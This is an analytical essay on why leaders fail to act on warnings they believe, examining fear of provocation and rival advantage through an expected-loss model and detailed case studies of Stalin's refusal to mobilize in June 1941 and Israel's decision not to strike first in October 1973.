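# Fear of Provocation and Rival Advantage as Reasons Leaders Do Not Act on Warnings

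## Why would a leader who believes a warning still not act on it?

A warning is a message, to someone able to act, that a specific harm is likely unless someone intervenes. A response is what the recipient then does, such as calling up reserves, dispersing aircraft or stopping a project. The warning-response gap is the distance between receiving a warning and taking action that fits it. Most of what scholars know about the gap comes from twentieth-century surprise attacks on states. Later work also covers pandemics, cyberattacks and human rights violations, and the same problem has come up in the debate over whether to slow development of artificial intelligence (AI).

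Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 book on Pearl Harbor opened the modern study of surprise attack, wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision" (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A country can be unready even when its intelligence service has done its part well. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, two scholars at the Norwegian Intelligence School, distinguish between Type A failures, in which the service does not detect the threat or does not pass on word of it, and Type B failures, in which policymakers get the warning and do not act (Proctor, *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, 2025, a review of their collection of case studies).

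The best-known account of Type B failures is by the American political scientist Richard Betts. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he studied cases from the German offensive in western Europe in 1940 to the Arab-Israeli wars, and argued that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. In an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he had already argued that authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", and that reorganizing the agencies would not fix this. The victims in his cases always knew something about the coming attack. Meneses Ciuffardi, in a review of *Surprise Attack*, notes that the French in 1940 were unsure how the Germans would attack, the Soviets in 1941 were unsure when the Germans would attack, and the Americans later that year were unsure where the Japanese would attack.

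According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett found that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defense officials who were pursuing other policies mostly failed to recognize it. "Unambiguous" seems too strong for Korea, though. O'Rourke, in *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, reports that General MacArthur's Far East Command warned Washington of a North Korean attack more than 1,200 times in the year before June 1950. An official who receives over three warnings a day while nothing happens will learn to discount them.

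Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, goes further than Betts and writes that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century worked. This can only be true of the opening attack in a war, because Japan tried to surprise the Americans at Midway in June 1942 and was itself surprised. Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compares that battle with Pearl Harbor six months earlier. He concludes that analysts had the information and presented it both times, and that the main difference was that Admiral Nimitz was receptive before Midway while the commanders before Pearl Harbor were not. Dahl's cases of terrorism support Betts less well. Before the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa and the attacks of September 11, 2001, a lack of specific intelligence mattered about as much as inattentive leaders did. Betts's thesis is therefore strongest for attacks by one state's armed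 forces on another, where preparations are large and hard to hide.

### Disbelief and fear of the consequences

Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) describes the warning-response gap as policymakers' tendency not to take early warnings seriously, "let alone act upon" them. She traces the idea to George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997). Her description groups taking a warning seriously with acting on it, but a leader can take a warning very seriously and still do nothing.

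Betts's material has the same ambiguity. The publisher's summary of his book gives "disbelief" as the cause of surprise, yet its example is Stalin, who had abundant warning of German designs and thought he could avert an attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. That is a belief about the effects of responding, and a leader can hold it while believing the danger is real. Betts's own statement of the thesis, which O'Rourke quotes, is broader, attributing surprise mainly to political leaders' unwillingness to believe intelligence "or to react to it with sufficient dispatch".

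Plain disbelief means thinking that the event will not happen. The French and German governments doubted Washington in the winter of 2021–22, when it told them that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Ikani attributes their doubts largely to the American failure over Iraq two decades earlier, made worse by the recent surprise at the fall of Kabul. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Such disbelief is often a sensible habit. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and said that he "was only wrong twice" in denying every year that war was coming.

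A leader who believes a warning may still not act for fear that acting will make things worse. Better evidence ought to move a leader who doubts the warning, but it may do nothing for one who already accepts it and fears the consequences of responding. In practice, doubt and fear are hard to separate, partly because a leader who expects acting to do serious harm has a motive to find the evidence thin. A rough way to tell them apart is to look at what the leader forbids. A leader who fears the enemy's reaction has a strong reason to stop subordinates from taking even quiet precautions, while one who expects no attack has little reason to do so.

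The distinction also weakens Dahl's comparison somewhat. The United States and Japan were already at war by the time of Midway, so Nimitz did not risk starting a war by acting on the warning. Some of the difference between the two cases may therefore come from the risks of responding rather than from how receptive the commanders were.

Some leaders believe the warning and do not fear the response, but cannot carry it out in time. American forces in the Philippines had nine hours' notice after Pearl Harbor, and Japanese aircraft still found American planes parked wingtip to wingtip. In *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Arnold separates obstacles to warning from obstacles to response. Among the obstacles to response, he distinguishes bureaucratic slowness from the tradeoffs that policymakers face, and fear of the consequences is one of those tradeoffs.

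### Who reacts

A leader may believe a warning but fear how others would react if he acted on it. The most familiar fear is of provoking the enemy, which means taking a defensive step that causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Mobilization (calling up reserves and moving forces to war positions) carries this risk because other states can usually see it and cannot easily tell whether it is defensive or preparation for an attack. Stalin's refusal to mobilize in June 1941 is the standard example.

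A leader may instead worry that acting first will lose the support of a third party, typically an ally whose weapons, money or votes the country will need once the fighting starts. Israel's leaders had this in mind in October 1973, when they decided against a preemptive strike (an attack on an enemy believed to be about to attack).

The other fear is of rival advantage, which a competitor gains by carrying on while the leader stops, slows down or spends resources on precaution. The competitor need not be hostile or react to the leader at all. Companies and governments usually give rival advantage as their reason for not slowing AI development in response to a warning.

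Several of these reasons can affect a single decision. Ikani, citing the Israeli scholar Michael Handel, notes that before the 1973 war Israeli leaders were also reluctant to mobilize because doing so might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would hurt Israel's economy.

This kind of reluctance can be justified. Under the Type B label, every warning that policymakers leave unanswered counts as a failure. Ikani is more forgiving and considers a warning politically successful if leaders receive it, take it seriously and weigh it, even if they then dismiss it "on substance". By that standard, a leader who holds back for good reasons has handled the warning properly.

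### When acting pays

A comparison of expected losses makes the question more exact. Suppose a leader who does nothing will lose L if the warning is true, and thinks it true with probability p. The expected loss from doing nothing is p·L. Acting has a sure cost C. If the warning is true, acting averts a share r of the loss, and the leader still suffers the rest, (1 − r)·L. If the warning is false, there is a chance q that acting will provoke an attack that was not otherwise coming, with loss W. The expected loss from acting is therefore C + p·(1 − r)·L + (1 − p)·q·W. Acting is the better choice when this total is smaller than p·L, which simplifies to:

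**p·r·L > C + (1 − p)·q·W**

- p is the chance that the warning is true, in the sense that the attack is coming whether or not the leader acts.
- r is the share of the loss that acting averts, either by blunting the attack or by leading the enemy to call it off.
- L is the loss if the attack comes and finds the country unprepared.
- C is the sure cost of acting, paid whether the warning proves true or false.
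- q is the chance that acting provokes an attack that was not otherwise coming.
- W is the loss from that provoked attack.

The left side is the expected loss that acting prevents, and the right side is the expected loss that it causes. As an invented example, let L and W both be 100, r be 0.4 and C be 5. If p is 0.5, acting prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 and causes one of 5 + 50q, so acting is better as long as q is below 0.3. A leader who thinks the warning has only a 50% chance of being right, and puts the risk of provocation as high as one in four, still does better by acting.

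| Chance the warning is true (p) | Expected saving (p·r·L) | Acting pays when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4 | never |
| 0.3 | 12 | q is below 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | q is below 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 28 | q is below about 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 36 | always, whatever q is |

The bottom row, where p = 0.9, matters most for the fear of provocation. There, acting saves 36 and loses at most 15, even if it would be certain to provoke an enemy who had no plan to attack. Acting cannot provoke an attack that the enemy has already decided on, so the danger exists only if the warning is false, which becomes less likely as p rises. With these numbers, the fear is no longer a sufficient reason to hold back once p passes 0.75. A leader who accepts a warning as nearly certain and still cites provocation is therefore either less convinced than he appears or worried about some other harm.

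The example is slightly biased against acting. It sets the loss from a provoked attack at 100, as if the country were unprepared, even though the leader has mobilized by then. If preparation also averts 40 percent of the loss from a provoked attack, W is 60, and at p = 0.5 acting is the better choice for any q below 0.5.

An enemy who has decided to attack may strike sooner on seeing the defender prepare, which lowers r. The enemy may also still be undecided. Admiral Yamamoto began planning the Pearl Harbor attack in January 1941, but the Japanese General Staff resisted the plan until October, as Arnold recounts. That summer, a warning of the attack would have been neither true nor false. A visible defensive step could plausibly tip an undecided enemy's decision in either direction.

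A diplomatic loss is part of C, so it does not shrink as the warning becomes more certain. Suppose acting first would lose the leader an ally's support worth 20, which raises C from 5 to 25. At p = 0.5, acting is no longer worthwhile, even with no risk of provocation. If the support is worth 35, C rises to 40, and acting is not worthwhile even when the warning is certain, because 40 is the most that acting could save. Better intelligence about the enemy would not help a leader in this position, but a change in the ally's attitude would. If the ally's withdrawal is only possible, C should include that loss multiplied by its probability.

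A rival who carries on can affect both sides of the comparison. The position lost to the rival adds to C. More seriously, if the rival's activity can cause the same harm that the warning describes, then stopping one's own activity averts less of it, and r falls. If r falls from 0.4 to 0.05 in the example, acting saves at most 5, which only equals the original C. Here too a leader could be certain that the warning is true and still find that acting alone is not worthwhile. But if the danger comes only from the leader's own project, a rival who carries on does not change r and affects the comparison only through the value of the lost position.

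Waiting for better evidence sometimes helps, but it also lowers r, because forces need time to get ready. According to O'Rourke, a NATO study of the late 1970s estimated that full readiness would take most of a week after political leaders gave the order. By the time the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of December 7, 1941, it may have been too late for effective military action. If a leader waits until p has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and r has meanwhile dropped from 0.4 to 0.05, acting saves 4.5 and costs at least 5. Acting would have been worthwhile at the start, when the warning was as likely to be wrong as right, but it no longer is. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, in a passage that SKMurphy quotes. He wrote that people cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure that it is the occasion,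 "which is usually too late".

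## Why did Stalin refuse to mobilize in June 1941?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union at first light on June 22, 1941, with at least three million of its own soldiers and half a million from its allies. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and then divided Poland, which gave them a common border. Joseph Stalin had received warnings of the attack for about six months, but he ordered full mobilization only after it had begun. Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin follows the last day before the invasion hour by hour in *When Stalin Faced Hitler*, an essay reposted by the Greek website Anixneuseis.

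### The warnings of spring 1941

On December 18, 1940, Adolf Hitler signed *Operation Barbarossa* (1940), which ordered the armed forces to be ready "to crush Soviet Russia in a quick campaign" even before the war with Britain ended. Ten days later, Soviet military intelligence in Berlin reported that the order existed, according to the political scientist Cynthia Roberts in Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues' *Roundtable XX-30* (2019), a set of reviews of Kotkin's biography of Stalin.

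More warnings came in the spring. By the end of April, two Soviet agents in Berlin, "Starshina" at air force headquarters and "Korsikanets" in the economics ministry, had reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack, though neither could give a date. Hill's (2010) *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?* also describes a message from Winston Churchill about German tank divisions moving toward southern Poland, which the British had learned of by reading German signals. By May 5, Soviet military intelligence counted 103 to 107 German divisions near the border. On May 15, Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo posing as a German journalist, telegraphed that the attack would come between June 20 and 22, according to Burden's *An Analysis of why Stalin is to Blame for the German Invasion*.

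Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew* cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings. But one intelligence report had predicted war in March 1941 and another in April or May. Kotkin writes that by late June, 14 predicted dates had passed without an attack. In an interview, *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson says that Soviet military intelligence itself described some of the warnings as British provocations.

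Stalin's officials also had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. On March 20 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, passed on a report that Germany would attack between May 15 and June 15, but added that talk of inevitable war that spring was disinformation. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had lost the job for contradicting Stalin, and the regime had him shot in October 1941.

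The generals took the threat more seriously than Stalin did. In a plan dated May 15, Semyon Timoshenko, the defense commissar, and Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, proposed attacking the German forces while they were still assembling. They pointed out that Germany had already mobilized and could "deliver a surprise blow" before the Red Army deployed. Stalin reportedly answered, "What, have you lost your mind? You want to provoke the Germans?" He also resisted most of the milder steps his commanders urged to raise readiness. It is unclear how hard they pressed him. Hill suspects that Zhukov and others later exaggerated how far they had spoken against Stalin's views.

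On June 13 Moscow radio broadcast a denial of war rumors by TASS, the state news agency, and *Pravda* printed it the next day. In the statement, *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (1941), TASS said that Germany had made no demands, that rumors of an attack had no substance, and that German troops were presumably moving east for reasons "having nothing to do with Soviet-German relations". It called rumors of Soviet war preparations "lies and provocations". According to a press report of the broadcast, Papers Past's *Moscow's Denial*, the announcer said the rumors had spread particularly after the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, arrived in London.

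The remark about demands reads like an invitation to Berlin to make some. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, also asked to visit Berlin that month. The Germans put him off, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, called it "a naive request" in his diary on June 18.

### The night of June 21

Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a list of archive documents, includes a June 20 telegram from Sofia that named June 21 or 22 as the likely date of a clash. By the 21st the German embassy in Moscow was evacuating staff. At about two that afternoon Stalin telephoned the commander of the Moscow district and told him to bring the city's antiaircraft defenses to 75 percent of full readiness.

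That evening Zhukov reported that another German soldier had crossed the border and said the invasion would start within hours. He and Timoshenko reached Stalin's office at 8:50 with a draft directive and apparently urged a general mobilization. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the deserter to provoke a conflict, and Timoshenko answered that he and Zhukov believed the man.

Accounts differ on what happened to the draft. In one, it ordered the first line of troops to man its border positions. Stalin suspected that the Germans had sent the deserter to produce this reaction, and he replaced the order with a warning to watch for "provocative actions" and do nothing else without special orders. In Kotkin's version, Stalin accepted the generals' draft, and they managed to remove a sentence of his that told commanders to meet any attacking Germans and settle the matter.

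Directive Number 1, as Kotkin quotes it, fits his version better because it sends troops to their positions. It warned of a possible surprise attack on June 22 or 23. Troops were to secretly occupy the firing positions on the border during the night, disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn, and bring all units to readiness. They were to "refrain from any kind of provocative action" and take no further measures without specific instructions. The directive was an alert, which raises the readiness of forces already in place. Kotkin calls it an order for full-scale mobilization, but nothing in the passages he quotes calls up reserves.

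Timoshenko and Zhukov left to send the directive at 10:20 p.m., and each headquarters then had to pass it down to the next. According to a telegram on a personal website, *Execute not pardon*, the Baltic district relayed it to two armies at 2:25 a.m. and told them not to fire on German planes unless the planes attacked. The Western district sent it to its 3rd, 4th and 10th Armies on June 22, according to the Presidential Library's archive list *June (starting June 22)*. Kotkin writes that most of the front-line units that should have received the directive never did. German advance parties, many of them in Red Army uniforms, had already crossed the border and cut communications.

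At daylight German aircraft destroyed Soviet planes on the ground at airfields in western Russia. German troops captured Soviet soldiers in their barracks and seized every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern tip of the Carpathians. Moscow issued its first order to counterattack only after this, several hours after sunrise, according to a US Army history, *The World Will Hold Its Breath*. By Kotkin's figures, the Soviets had about 9,500 aircraft in the west and the Germans had 2,700. Within days, Hill writes, the Germans had destroyed most of the Soviet airpower and mechanized forces.

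### Stalin's reasoning

Roberts quotes Stalin as saying, "If we do not provoke Hitler, there will not be war." Stalin thought war was possible in 1941, but he expected it to come as a German reaction to some incident and did not believe that Hitler had already decided on it.

By Kotkin's account, Stalin regarded general mobilization as tantamount to war. Roberts suggests that the precedent of 1914 may have misled him. That year the Tsar mobilized, the Kaiser mobilized in reply, and war followed.

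Stalin also thought that the British wanted an incident, and they did stand to gain from one. Britain was fighting Germany with no ally on the continent, and a German-Soviet war would have relieved the pressure on it. Stalin therefore read Churchill's warnings as an attempt to make him mobilize, so that Germany would have to attack. In May, Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew alone to Britain to propose peace, and British intelligence used the episode to keep Moscow guessing about whether talks were under way.

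Stalin's suspicion of the German generals began in September 1939, when German units in Poland crossed the line agreed with Moscow and Hitler ordered them back, angering his commanders. Stalin concluded that Hitler kept his bargains and that the danger came from the German army. On this view, a frontier clash might allow the generals to force Hitler into war.

Stalin could explain the German buildup as pressure for concessions. The Germans fed his spies reports that Hitler would present demands before doing anything else, and Stalin apparently expected him to ask for Ukraine, the Caucasian oil fields and passage for German troops. As a result, even his best agents reported that war was coming and that an ultimatum would come first. Soviet intelligence estimates fitted this view, placing 120 to 122 German divisions in the east and about as many facing Britain, when some 200 German and allied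 divisions stood on the Soviet border.

The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, also in the roundtable, writes that until the end of May British intelligence, like Stalin, took the German buildup for pressure ahead of negotiations. Hitler may also have reassured Stalin personally. Steury discusses two letters of questionable authenticity in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that the troops were in the east to escape British bombing and gave his word of honor that Germany would not attack.

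An ultimatum would have suited Stalin, because he could have dragged out the talks until it was too late in the year for Germany to invade. The Red Army was still reorganizing after its poor performance against Finland in 1939–40. Only about half of its officers had completed military school, partly because Stalin had purged so many of their predecessors. Molotov recalled decades later that Stalin did not expect to meet the Germans as equals before 1943.

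Stalin also underestimated the risk of delay. He assumed that even after the first shots, the Germans would need at least two weeks to bring up their main forces, which would give him time to mobilize too. His military planners made a similar assumption, although the German campaigns in Poland and France had already shown it was wrong.

### What he allowed and what he forbade

Stalin did make preparations, as long as he thought that they would not alarm the Germans:

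- In late April and early May he approved moving troops west from the Trans-Baikal and Far Eastern districts, and smaller numbers from the Urals and Siberia.
- In early June the army used "large-scale wargames" as a cover for filling out divisions and fortified regions, partly with reservists.
- Work continued on fortifying the new border, though by June 22 builders had finished only half of the planned works.

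These measures left the army far short of a war footing. The mobilization plan assigned 6.5 million men to the western Soviet Union, but only 2.9 million were there by June 22.

Stalin was much stricter near the border. He barred troops from taking up combat positions and Soviet planes from flying within six miles of the frontier. But he let German reconnaissance planes fly deep into Soviet territory more than 200 times. David Murphy, whom Burden cites, considers this probably Stalin's greatest single error of the period. According to Zhukov's memoirs, Stalin even let in German teams who said they were looking for the graves of First World War soldiers.

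Stalin allowed some mobilization but refused an alert. This is odd if he feared provoking Germany, since bringing divisions from Siberia looks more threatening than dispersing aircraft already at the front. He may have hoped to deter the Germans and reassure them at the same time. Kotkin thinks he tolerated German reconnaissance flights partly to show them how large the Red Army was.

Some writers see the same deployments as preparation for a Soviet attack. Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1978, argued in *Icebreaker* that Germany only just struck first. Supporters of this view cite the plan of May 15 and a speech of May 5 in which Stalin told graduating officers that it was time to go from defense to offense. Most historians reject this view. Stalin turned the plan down, and at least four or five versions of the speech exist. According to *Failure and Success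 in the First Months of the Great Patriotic War* (Holtrop, 2000), David Glantz argued that the Red Army was too weak in 1941 for the claim to hold. According to Reviews in History, Gorodetsky's research undermined it further. In *Stalin's War and Peace* (2021), Khrushcheva similarly criticizes a newer book by McMeekin, which she thinks treats Stalin as practically omniscient. The German chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote that "we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking". But Soviet doctrine was offensive, and Hill thinks Stalin at least considered striking first that May. If he meant to fight on his own terms in 1942 or later, he had one more reason to avoid war in 1941.

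### What could an alert still have provoked?

By the time the warnings reached Stalin, Hitler had ordered preparations for the invasion and the German army was carrying them out, so a Soviet alert could not have caused the war. At most it could have changed the date, the conditions or Germany's excuse for attacking.

Molotov later defended the policy as a way to delay the German attack. If the Soviet leaders had heeded their intelligence and given Hitler "the slightest excuse", Molotov said, "he would have attacked us earlier." This defense concedes that Hitler would have attacked anyway, so an alert risked only an earlier war.

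An earlier attack also probably would not have been worse for the Soviet Union. In May the Germans were still assembling their army. By the afternoon of June 21 the German high command had sent out the code word for war, so an alert could have brought the attack forward by only a few hours. The Germans did not want Moscow to react early. In the December order, they warned of "most serious political and military disadvantages" if the Soviets discovered the preparations (in another translation, GHI's *Directive No. 21*, 1940).

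A Soviet alert would have made Hitler's propaganda easier, since he presented the invasion as a response to a Soviet buildup. But he attacked without that help, even though Stalin had succeeded in looking harmless. Hitler had good information about Soviet intentions. On May 24 his ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich von der Schulenburg, argued in a report to Berlin that Soviet policy aimed to avoid a conflict, according to *Analytical List of Documents*, a published list of German documents.

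Roberts argues that counter-mobilization and a strong defense are the best way to deter a planned attack, so Stalin chose the wrong response because he had misidentified the threat. However, deterrence might not have worked on Hitler. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish leader, Marshal Mannerheim, that he had not known how many tanks the Soviets had, and that he would have invaded even if he had. If this is true, a Soviet alert would neither have provoked the war nor prevented it, and its value would have depended on how well the army fought.

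Stalin could not read the German order, and he had no agent in Hitler's inner circle. Until about the end of May, his theory that Hitler wanted concessions was reasonable. British intelligence believed much the same thing, with better access to German signals. The theory then became harder to defend, because Hitler would have had to ask for concessions at some point, and he had not. He had even refused to receive Molotov. In the last days before the invasion, German embassy staff were packing, German soldiers were removing the barbed wire on their side of the border, and Soviet intelligence reported that Finland, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia were also ready for war. By June 21 a planned attack was a much more likely explanation, so the risk of provoking Germany was small.

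Stalin could also have prepared in ways that were hard to mistake for aggression. Kotkin suggests that he could have conspicuously pulled troops back from the frontier, which would have undercut Hitler's public case for war. The withdrawal would probably also have put some of those troops out of reach of the first German attack.

### What earlier readiness would have saved

Hill concludes that if Soviet forces had been deployed defensively, with even part of them properly ready, far more troops could probably have helped wear down the Germans in June and July. Border units lacked "elementary" readiness, including standing defenses against tanks, because of the wish to avoid provocation. An earlier alert could have quickly fixed some of this by giving crews time to disperse their aircraft and soldiers time to reach their posts before the Germans attacked.

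However, an alert in mid-June would have achieved only one of the two changes his conclusion covers. The Red Army stood too far forward and without depth because its plans assumed it would soon go on the offensive. A defensive deployment would have required a different strategy well before June. Units were also short of fuel and ammunition, and many tank formations were badly understrength.

Full mobilization might even have increased Soviet losses in the first weeks. *Planning for war* (Roberts, 1995) finds that the generals, unlike Stalin, expected an invasion, but that they underestimated how hard the German army could strike. If more divisions had been near the border, the Germans could have encircled more of them. Hill notes that the second line of Soviet forces was too far back to support the first, but this distance may have saved it from encirclement, and it fought better later. Burden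 reports Gorodetsky's view that Stalin could at best have softened the invasion. Even that would have mattered a great deal in a war that killed 27 million Soviet people.

The Soviet navy can be compared with the army and air force. A second extract from Presidential Library's *June (starting June 22)* lists a message from the navy's commissar, Nikolai Kuznetsov, warning the Northern, Baltic and Black Sea fleets and two river flotillas of a possible German attack. Anatoly Lifshits, a Soviet veteran, recalled that Kuznetsov had arranged in advance for a single radioed word to mean combat readiness, while army commanders were still writing long coded messages. Lifshits said that in the first days the navy lost no warships and the air force lost almost everything.

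This account relies on one man's memory, and the comparison favors the navy. The army faced three million invading soldiers at dawn, and the German air force concentrated on airfields rather than naval bases. Still, the comparison suggests that slow communication was part of the army's trouble. Stalin approved the army's alert at about ten in the evening, and a prearranged signal might have reached the airfields before the bombers did.

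### Fear or disbelief?

Stalin went to great lengths to keep his troops from manning their positions, which suggests that he was afraid of provoking Germany. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party boss of Ukraine, recalled that Stalin felt in June that danger was imminent, and the order about Moscow's antiaircraft guns supports Khrushchev's account.

There is also good evidence that Stalin did not believe the warnings. When "Starshina" reported in mid-June that the attack could come at any time, Stalin wrote that the man was "not a 'source'" but a disinformer. Burden argues that Stalin's fear of provocation mattered less than his fixed ideas about German intentions, especially his belief that Hitler would not start a second front before defeating Britain.

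The two explanations are more compatible than this suggests. Stalin believed that war might break out within days, but he did not believe that Hitler had decided on it. His fear of provocation depended on that disbelief, because avoiding an incident was pointless if Hitler was going to attack anyway. The fear may also have strengthened the disbelief. Hill suggests that once Stalin had rejected striking first, further warnings may have made him less willing to accept the threat, since they showed how vulnerable his decision had left him.

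Stalin's inaction in June 1941 is a weaker example of a leader believing a warning but holding back than its reputation implies. Molotov described the policy that way, but he was defending it decades later and had good reason to make it sound deliberate. Stalin's behavior on the morning of the invasion suggests that he had not believed the warnings. Germany had already attacked, so he no longer had reason to fear provoking an invasion. Yet when his staff woke him with the news, as Mallinson (2021) recounts, he insisted that the German generals must be responsible, not Hitler, and he took hours to order his forces to fight back by every means.

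## Why did Israel decide not to strike first in October 1973?

Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, believed the warning she received before dawn on October 6, 1973, that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. She called up the reserves but refused to let the air force strike first. Unlike Stalin, who had worried about how Germany would react to his preparations, Meir worried about how the United States would react, because she expected to need its weapons and its support at the United Nations.

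Israel had struck first in June 1967, when it feared an Arab attack was imminent, and within days it took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt, the Golan Heights from Syria and the West Bank from Jordan. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted Sinai back. According to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, he knew his army could not retake all of it. He planned to seize a strip along the Suez Canal under cover of Soviet-made antiaircraft missiles and then negotiate from a stronger position. Syria would attack the Golan at the same time. Israel kept only a small standing army, so its defense depended on calling up some 200,000 reservists in time.

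Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range aircraft and more Scud missiles, and it mistook the Egyptian buildup for a yearly exercise. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* recounts that Israel had relied on getting 48 hours' notice to mobilize but got about ten.

### The message of October 5

On Friday, October 5, Israel was about to shut down for Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. The Egyptian and Syrian armies had massed on the borders, and overnight the Soviet Union had begun flying out the families of its advisers. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still rated war a "low probability". Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, and David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, were less sure. The army put its regular forces on the highest alert but did not call up reserves, because its leaders thought the regulars could hold until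 the reserves arrived.

That evening Meir's office sent a telegram to Mordechai Shalev, who was running the Israeli embassy in Washington. The Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014), an introduction to 14 declassified telegrams, summarizes it. Meir's office thought the buildup could mean either that Egypt and Syria feared an Israeli attack or that at least one of them intended to attack. It asked Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, to tell Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel had no intention of attacking, but would respond with all its strength if attacked. The telegram also had a request in the margin for some military equipment if an Arab attack came to look reasonably likely.

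The first explanation is fear of provocation. If the Arab armies had massed because they expected an Israeli attack, Israeli preparations could start a war that nobody had planned. Stalin had responded to a similar fear by keeping his troops out of their positions. The Israelis instead put their troops on alert and sent word that the alert was defensive, which was a much safer way to reduce the risk.

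The reassurance did not work, because the first explanation was wrong. According to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Sadat had decided on September 25 when to attack. The message was also slow to reach Kissinger, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly. His deputy, Brent Scowcroft, promised to relay it at once, but Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, a collection of declassified documents, writes that Kissinger apparently received it only the next morning.

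### The morning of October 6

At 3:50 a.m. Meir's military secretary, Israel Lior, called her to say Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, had heard this in London from Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian who spied for Israel. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir replied, "I knew that this would happen," and asked what to do now.

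The full report, which the Israel State Archives has translated as *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, was unusually specific. The attack would come "towards evening" on both fronts. The Egyptians would build five or six bridges over the canal, take a strip about ten kilometers deep and try to hold it. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99 percent, allowing that Sadat might still change his mind. According to the Israel State Archives (2023), the telegram moved Israeli estimates from low probability to near certainty, though Zeira still doubted that morning that Sadat would go through with it.

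At 8:05 Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two ministers, Yigal Allon and Israel Galili. The minutes, published in part in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, show one dispute over mobilization and another over a first strike. Elazar wanted to call up 200,000 reservists immediately and strike Syria from the air at noon, which he said would give Israel "a huge advantage and save many lives". Dayan proposed calling up 50,000 to 60,000 men, and more during the night if necessary. He would not attack "even five minutes beforehand", though he was willing to hit Syria if Egypt opened fire.

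Dayan gave the same reason on both points. He argued that if Israel called up all its reserves before anyone had fired a shot, the world would say that Israel was the aggressor. Elazar answered that 70,000 men would look no better to diplomats than 200,000, and that calling up the larger number might show the Arabs they had lost the element of surprise. He said the world would blame Israel for starting the war "anyway," and that he would rather Israel take the blame and win.

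Meir sided with Elazar on the call-up, saying that Israel had to be in the best possible position if war came. Dayan gave way and said that Elazar should call up the whole reserve. Burr puts the number mobilized at 100,000 and says the process was disorganized and took several days. Meir called a first strike "very tempting", but said that this was not 1967 and other countries would not believe Israel. She formally put off the decision, though the archive's historians think that she had already made it.

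Meir did act on the warning. Within hours she took one measure that her most senior soldier recommended, overruling her defense minister. She decided against striking first because she thought it would do too much diplomatic damage. War was now almost certain, so the previous day's fear of provoking it no longer applied, but the diplomatic damage from a first strike would have been as great as before.

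Elazar himself did not insist on an immediate decision about the strike. He said there were four hours left to talk to the Americans, who might confirm by noon that an attack was certain. This was unrealistic because it was about two in the morning in New York, and Kissinger was asleep until six, which was noon in Israel. American intelligence was also no better informed. According to a White House staff memorandum from that morning, described by Burr, US intelligence thought a quarrel between the Arabs and the Soviets was more likely than an attack on Israel.

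Israel also had a less drastic option than a strike. Marwan thought that news reports showing that Israel knew the plan and was ready might stop the war, and Zamir recommended considering this. According to *'Wrong assessments'* in Australian Jewish News, Allon wanted to leak the plan to the press before noon, but Meir agreed only to tell foreign diplomats. Kissinger told Egypt's foreign minister that morning that Washington had reports of a coming attack, and the attack went ahead. But it was at most two hours away by then, so this is weak evidence of what a public announcement at eight might have done.

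At 10:15 Meir met the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating. He asked whether Israel would strike first, and she promised that it would not, "although it would make the situation much easier for us". She asked the Americans to keep trying to prevent the war.

An aide woke Kissinger at six with news of the coming attack. Kissinger called the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and then Shalev. In *Report to the President*, Kissinger (1973) told Richard Nixon that he had warned Shalev "there must be no preemptive strike". Once Israel assured him that it would not strike first, he passed the assurance to the Soviets and the Egyptians and added that the United States would oppose any such strike. He then told Shalev that Washington had "undertaken a commitment" on Israel's behalf. If Israel had struck after that, it would have broken both its own assurance and Kissinger's commitment.

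When Meir promised at 10:15 that morning not to strike first, it was 4:15 in New York and Kissinger had not yet woken. His later calls reinforced a decision she had already made, so the times do not support the suggestion in some accounts that he held Israel back.

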